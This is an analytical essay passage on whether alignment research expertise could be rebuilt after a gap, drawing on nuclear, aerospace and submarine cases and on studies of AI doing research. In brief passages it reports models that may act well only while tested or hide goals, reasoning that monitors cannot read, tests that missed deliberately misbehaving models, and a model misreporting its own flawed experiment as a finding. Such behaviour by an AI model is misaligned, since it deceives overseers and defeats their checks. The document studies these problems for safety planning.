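These training times are long relative to a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Someone who joined MATS on the first day of that period and took the extension would finish after about 9 to 15 months. The fastest newcomers could run experiments sooner, but AI systems will probably need the least help with that work. Nearly everyone making the difficult decisions would have started before the period began.

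### What became of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how an organization can lose its alignment researchers without the field losing their work. In December 2023, Leike, Sutskever, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and nine colleagues published the weak-teacher problem and a way to score it. Anthropic later gave both to its nine copies of Claude. The team broke up in 2024. Leike and Kirchner went to Anthropic, and Kirchner later helped write the study of ten alignment failures.

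Two and a half years after the original paper, AI systems at a rival company that some of the team had joined were doing part of the work the team had hoped to automate. The published method surely helped, since anyone could use it. But the people also kept working on closely related problems, so their skills had little time to fade.

This is weak evidence that a field could recover after a real gap, because the researchers had another well-funded laboratory to go to and nobody had to relearn the subject from old papers. It is also hard to tell what OpenAI lost, because other alignment staff remained and the company has not published an account of how the departures affected it. The breakup does show that a company cannot count on keeping its expertise just because the wider field still has it.

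### The claims on which the sides part

Everyone in this dispute accepts that AI will do more of the research. They disagree first about how well people can judge work they could not have done. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Optimists and skeptics alike often expected AI to have more trouble coming up with research ideas than carrying them out. Two thought that ideas were easy to produce and that the real difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

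An experiment could in principle measure people's alignment judgment. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about a proposed research program, suggests giving safety researchers faulty AI-generated work without warning them and seeing whether they find the flaws. Researchers who missed fairly simple flaws could not be expected to catch subtle ones. However, the post's author concluded that the experiment mostly would not work as designed. Trials of AI assistance to novices in other fields offer some evidence, but they don't test alignment judgment directly.

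Another disagreement is over how much experiments can settle. Carlsmith expects researchers to resolve most disputes about an experiment by running further ones, as biologists do. Bowkis and colleagues think the most important experiment is too dangerous to run. A recent result partly supports both views. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to misbehave, including one called "Hacker-Opus." The tests people rely on can evidently be wrong, but researchers were able to discover this by experiment because they had trained those models themselves and knew the right answer. They would not have that advantage with a new system whose goals nobody knew.

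The sides also disagree about how long today's expertise will remain useful. Leike said in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode," because their models were not really superhuman. Methods can also become obsolete. Many researchers now monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but Lermen points to work on models that reason in a form people cannot read. If such models became common, someone who had spent years learning to interpret written reasoning might have to relearn much of the job.

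How much this matters depends on when powerful systems arrive. If they arrive within a few years, they will probably resemble current ones, as Carlsmith expects. People who already understand current models will then be useful, and there will be little time to train others. If the systems take decades, more of today's knowledge will be out of date, but newcomers will have time to learn whatever has replaced it. Present expertise is therefore most useful if timelines are short, because nobody could rebuild it quickly enough. That is a good reason to train some people now even if long timelines seem more likely, but it is not enough to determine how many.

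## How the cases compare, and how well they fit alignment research

Whether to train alignment researchers now depends partly on how long it would take to train them later. In the historical cases, people took from a few months to more than a decade to regain what they had lost, but some were trying to regain much more than others.

### The cases side by side

In this table, recovery time runs from the start of a serious effort. The amount of money is the closest published figure for the cost of recovery, and it usually covers much more than that.

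| Case | Gap | What survived | Could people test the result? | Time and money | Main cost other than lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copy of the first bomb | None (newcomer) | Stolen plans | Yes, by exploding it | 4 years | Fissile material |
| British copy of the first bomb | None (newcomer) | Plans from memory, over 20 veterans | Yes, by exploding it | 5 years | Fissile material |
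| US warhead design | 34 years without a nuclear test | Records, codes, test data, a shrinking group of veterans | Only in part | Unknown; stewardship cost over $8 billion a year by 2015 | Research machines and care of old warheads |
| Fogbank | About 17 years between production runs | Some records, a pilot plant, few workers | Yes, except in a nuclear explosion | About 2 years of trial production; $69 million overrun | A new plant that opened late |
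| Plutonium pits | 18 years, then 13 | A research plant and some skilled staff | Yes, except in a nuclear explosion | 14 years to the first stockpile pit; now $23.5 billion for one building | Buildings, equipment, changes of plan |
| F-1 engine | About 40 years | Whole engines, most drawings, taped interviews, some veterans | Yes, on a test stand | At least 5 months for one component; no complete engine | Missing suppliers and tools |
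| SLS rocket | 37 years after the Saturn V, almost none after the Shuttle | Shuttle engines, plants and staff | Yes, in flight | 12 years; $23.8 billion | Contracts and unsteady funding |
| Orion heat shield | About 40 years | Apollo's material and method | Yes, though the first ground tests missed the fault | About 2 years to explain the damage | A new design and flight path |
| Astute submarines | Almost 20 years in design | The shipyard, a reduced staff, sparse drawings | Yes, in trials | 57 months late; £1.35 billion over the contract price | A price set too low, weak supervision |
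| TriStar airliner | None (a slump in output) | The factory and part of the workforce | Yes, in flight | Labor hours still high after output recovered | A new variant, perhaps missing parts |
| F-22 fighter | About 5 years | 95% of the tooling | Yes, in flight | Never restarted; estimate of 5 years and $9.9 billion | Obsolete parts and electronics |

The length of the gap is a poor predictor of how long recovery takes. The F-1 had a much longer gap than Fogbank but a quicker recovery, because running an old component is easier than making new material. The tasks in the table differ too much in size to show whether a longer gap makes the same task harder, though RAND's submarine model and Benkard's aircraft formula both imply that it does.

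Most of the money went to things other than relearning. Fogbank is the only case with even a rough figure for the cost of lost know-how alone, $22 million of the $69 million overrun. In the other cases, the cost of lost skill is mixed with other costs, such as construction by people who were out of practice.

### What made recovery faster or slower

People progressed fastest when they could soon see whether what they tried had worked. The Orion investigation shows this better than any comparison between cases, because the same engineers were stuck while they had a poor ground test and could check their explanation once they had a good test.

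Having a working example also helped. The F-1 team could measure a finished engine wherever the drawings were incomplete, and the undamaged parts of Orion's heat shield gave investigators their best clue. The team remaking Fogbank had old material to examine, but no working plant where they could watch it being made correctly.

The evidence on how much veterans help is more mixed than their reputation suggests. Experienced people helped at Barrow and on the F-1, but no one can separate their contribution from other factors in either case. Britain had veterans of Los Alamos, but it did not copy the bomb faster than the Soviet Union did.

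A stronger reason to keep some experienced people is that their number limits how many newcomers an organization can train at once. The submarine designers RAND studied and the pit workers at Los Alamos both face this limit. More money can pay for more trainees, but mentors take time to develop.

Recovery was slower when people changed the method as they restarted, as they did with Fogbank, Orion's heat shield and Astute. They had sensible reasons, such as safety rules or the hope of saving labor, but each change also removed something that the old method had supplied, or may have supplied, without anyone planning it. This problem is likely when people restart old work after a long gap, because the old method is rarely available in full.

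### The recoveries nobody writes about

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. Auditors investigate programs that run late, and journalists like stories about lost know-how. Nobody has a reason to write a report about a factory that restarts after ten years with only a few weeks of problems. Rocketdyne restarted production of the Delta rocket's engines in 1989 after a gap of 21 years, and far fewer people have heard of that than of Fogbank.

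The bias could be large. Suppose 10 of every 100 restarts go badly, and people write up eight of those but only two of the 90 that go well. Then 80% of the recorded cases would be failures, even though only 10% of all restarts went badly. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have compiled the list of restarts needed to work out the real ones.

The hardest recoveries may also leave no record of how long they would have taken, because an organization that expects a restart to be too expensive may never attempt it, as happened with the F-22. A decline in judgment can go unrecorded too if no test exposes it. But for products with a clear test, the famous cases probably make recovery look harder than it usually is.

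Comparisons with similar work support this suspicion. The Seawolf submarine and Y-12's lithium building had no gap, yet they overran their first estimates by a larger percentage than Astute and the Savannah River pit plant did. Thompson's study of the Liberty ships, which covered both good and bad shipyards, found little or no forgetting, though it can't show the effect of a long gap.

### What would be easier to rebuild in alignment

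Alignment research needs no plutonium, gloveboxes or supplier of discontinued parts, so most of the costs in the table's last column would not arise. The sums in the table are therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to rebuild alignment expertise. Researchers do need computing power and access to strong models, and a government assembling its own team in an emergency might have to get both from the companies it wanted to check.

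Alignment papers and code are mostly public, whereas nearly everything about Fogbank is secret. The laser builders Collins studied could not build a working laser from papers alone, but code contains much more of the working detail than a paper does. A newcomer can run it, change one line and see what happens. Public code still leaves out most of the experiments that researchers abandoned, and their reasons for distrusting a method that produces good results. AI companies also keep secret much of what they know about training their models.

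Many alignment experiments are also cheap and quick. Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude cost about $18,000, while a nuclear test could cost tens of millions. A newcomer to alignment could probably see the results of more experiments in a year than a warhead designer saw in a career. This is good practice for questions a small experiment can answer.

Related skills would survive a pause as well. If everyone stopped working on alignment for five years, AI companies would still employ many people who knew how to train models, examine their internals and find faults in experiments. Civilian nuclear engineers would similarly preserve some of the skills needed for a bomb program. The people who returned to alignment would still have these skills, though they might also have habits formed in work where success can usually be measured.

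### What would be harder

"Recovery" may be the wrong word for alignment, because people who put off the work would have no finished skill to regain. They would also lack the knowledge that the task is possible, which helped France's bomb program and many other latecomers.

First attempts may therefore be a better comparison than restarts. The early plan for Los Alamos was for 43 people, but the laboratory grew to about 3,000. Rocketdyne needed about 2,000 full-scale tests to overcome the F-1's combustion instability. Both examples suggest that planners underestimate work nobody has done before, though they too are famous partly because they were so difficult. The examples support starting early, but if alignment expertise is still taking shape, people who train now can't be sure they are learning what later systems will require.

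Neither alignment researchers nor warhead designers can run the most informative experiment, but the designers have the advantage that plutonium behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. An AI model may recognize that it is being tested, and a model with a hidden goal could behave well until the test was over.

The time available could also be shorter than almost any recovery in the table. Only the F-1 team is known to have recovered anything within the 6 to 12 months that some forecasters allow for most alignment work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months after the end of 2026. Y-12's trial production of Fogbank took longer than that, even though its staff knew exactly what they were trying to make.

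Alignment research also changes while people are learning it. A plutonium pit made in 2030 has to do much the same thing as one made in 1989, so old knowledge of pits keeps most of its value. Where alignment methods become obsolete, a gap in expertise does less harm because some of the lost knowledge would have been useless anyway. But the gap is also harder to close by studying old work.

### The closest case

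Warhead design since 1992 fits alignment best. Designers have powerful computers and many partial experiments, but they must decide whether the results will hold for a complete warhead. Alignment researchers make the same kind of decision when they use results from weaker models or artificial tests to judge a system that people will rely on. The testing moratorium that began in 1958 suggests that a mistaken expert in either field can remain confident for years.

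The match is imperfect because the weapons designers learned from decades of nuclear tests before testing stopped. Alignment researchers have had no such period with systems more capable than people, so they are starting in roughly the position the designers were in after testing stopped.

The designers' judgment is the closest case to alignment research, but it provides the least evidence about recovery time. Nobody knows whether that judgment has declined, so the time needed to restore it is also unknown. The known recovery times come from products such as engines and warhead materials, where people could see when they had succeeded. Because success was visible, these cases are also less like alignment research.

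Training times may be more useful than recovery times. Warhead and submarine designers both said that much of their skill took five to ten years to acquire. Both groups had an interest in making their work sound hard to learn, and both might wait years to find out whether a decision had been right. Faster experiments could help alignment researchers learn more quickly, but only for the part of their judgment that the experiments test.

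Fogbank, Astute and the F-1 each match a smaller part of the problem. The F-1 is the most encouraging of the three, and it resembles the situation of a newcomer who takes over routine experiments using old code and stored models.

### AI help for beginners in a laboratory

Nearly all of these recoveries took place before people could use AI models. An organization that has lost its veterans could now give newcomers a model with access to every surviving report, which might help them find documents faster and understand them.

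No published trial seems to have tested this on pit workers, warhead designers or rocket engineers. The closest precedents, Sandia's searchable videotapes and NASA's computer model of the F-1, used other kinds of software. A language model could make such an archive easier to use, or help interview specialists before they retire. It could not find a measurement nobody had made, such as the impurity level in the old Fogbank, although it might suggest checking for an impurity.

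The best evidence on beginners comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a well-equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them the work. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

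Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three of the trial's core tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

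AI seems to have been most useful for getting started. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may be better than text for showing how to handle equipment or recognize healthy cells. This fits Collins's finding that people pick up much of a laboratory skill by watching, and it suggests that people can learn from recordings some of what they would otherwise learn from a colleague.

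The trial only partly supports the idea that tacit knowledge matters. Only nine of 153 participants completed the core tasks, even though they could use written and filmed instructions on the internet. But participants had only 156 hours and were not allowed to study between sessions, so some may have run out of time. Growing cells, a skill the researchers had assumed people need a mentor to learn, was also easier than they had expected.

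The trial also gives some evidence about judgment. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and the researchers think beginners may not know enough to recognize a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. Participants who used AI more did not do better on the cell task. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

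Specialists and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the models, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks. Their error is a reason for caution about expecting AI to make a later restart quick. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. It also had no group with a human teacher, so it can't show whether AI could replace a veteran or how much it would add to a veteran's teaching.

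### AI systems doing the research themselves

In alignment, AI systems may do much of the skilled work themselves instead of teaching people to do it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested how well AI systems do its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which tested six models on 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data center research and experiment planning. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

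In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this does not put AI 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was evaluating too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

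Catching this kind of mistake is part of an experienced researcher's job. The model could run an experiment and analyze the results, but it misinterpreted them. An alignment researcher who accepted a similar finding might conclude that a system lacked a dangerous ability when the test had only cut the system off.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which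 is a bad sign for plans to have AI check other AI.

If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so these weaknesses may not last. Epoch's staff set the standard, and some of what they look for may be house style. The test is better evidence that judgment currently lags behind technical skill than that the gap is permanent.

OpenAI's figures come from everyday work instead of a fixed test. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), the November sequel to its September report, estimates how often agents given a task by a researcher finish it without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results.

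| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Agents may do much better at checking training runs because they can usually tell from the data whether something has gone wrong.

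These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and that choice takes judgment. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. OpenAI produced the figures itself, and for its September report it used an AI system to judge whether each task succeeded. That method is reasonable for counting finished code but less reliable for assessing research.

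The people who worked with the agents still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop." They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas. In its September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded.

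Broader tests point the same way, though they too measure abilities that are still changing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. *The Epoch Brief* for July (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that AI struggled to learn from experience at a complicated board game. If that weakness is general, it matters here, because people acquire judgment largely by seeing how their earlier decisions turned out. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

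### Does AI shorten recovery, or the time available for it?

Besides helping beginners, AI could change the problem of lost skill more deeply, because a company can copy a trained model exactly and the model will not retire or die. If a model has acquired a skill that nobody has written down, the company keeps that skill for as long as it can run the model. None of the organizations in the table had anything like this. But companies replace their models every few months, and a new one may not judge things as the old one did. Somebody would have to check, and checking takes some of the same judgment.

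The amount of checking will also grow. The Rundown AI reports that by October, OpenAI researchers were each running an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work every day. In mathematics, where errors are easy to prove, they can be corrected quickly. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written results on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. An unsound argument that a model is safe might contain no error as easy to prove as a wrong sign, so it could go uncorrected for much longer.

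Heavy use of AI may also reduce the contact with colleagues through which people learn. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI says attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This surely saves time, but a beginner who brought a broken experiment to an experienced colleague could also learn what the colleague looked at first, and why. It is unknown whether people learn as much by watching an agent fix the problem, and OpenAI did not measure it.

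AI may also be bringing forward the date when people need the judgment. In an assessment summarized by The Rundown AI, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic had redacted much of the most informative evidence. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year's worth of progress takes a little over six months. AI would have to speed up the learning of judgment by about as much to leave latecomers no worse off, and the trial with laboratory beginners comes closest to measuring that effect.
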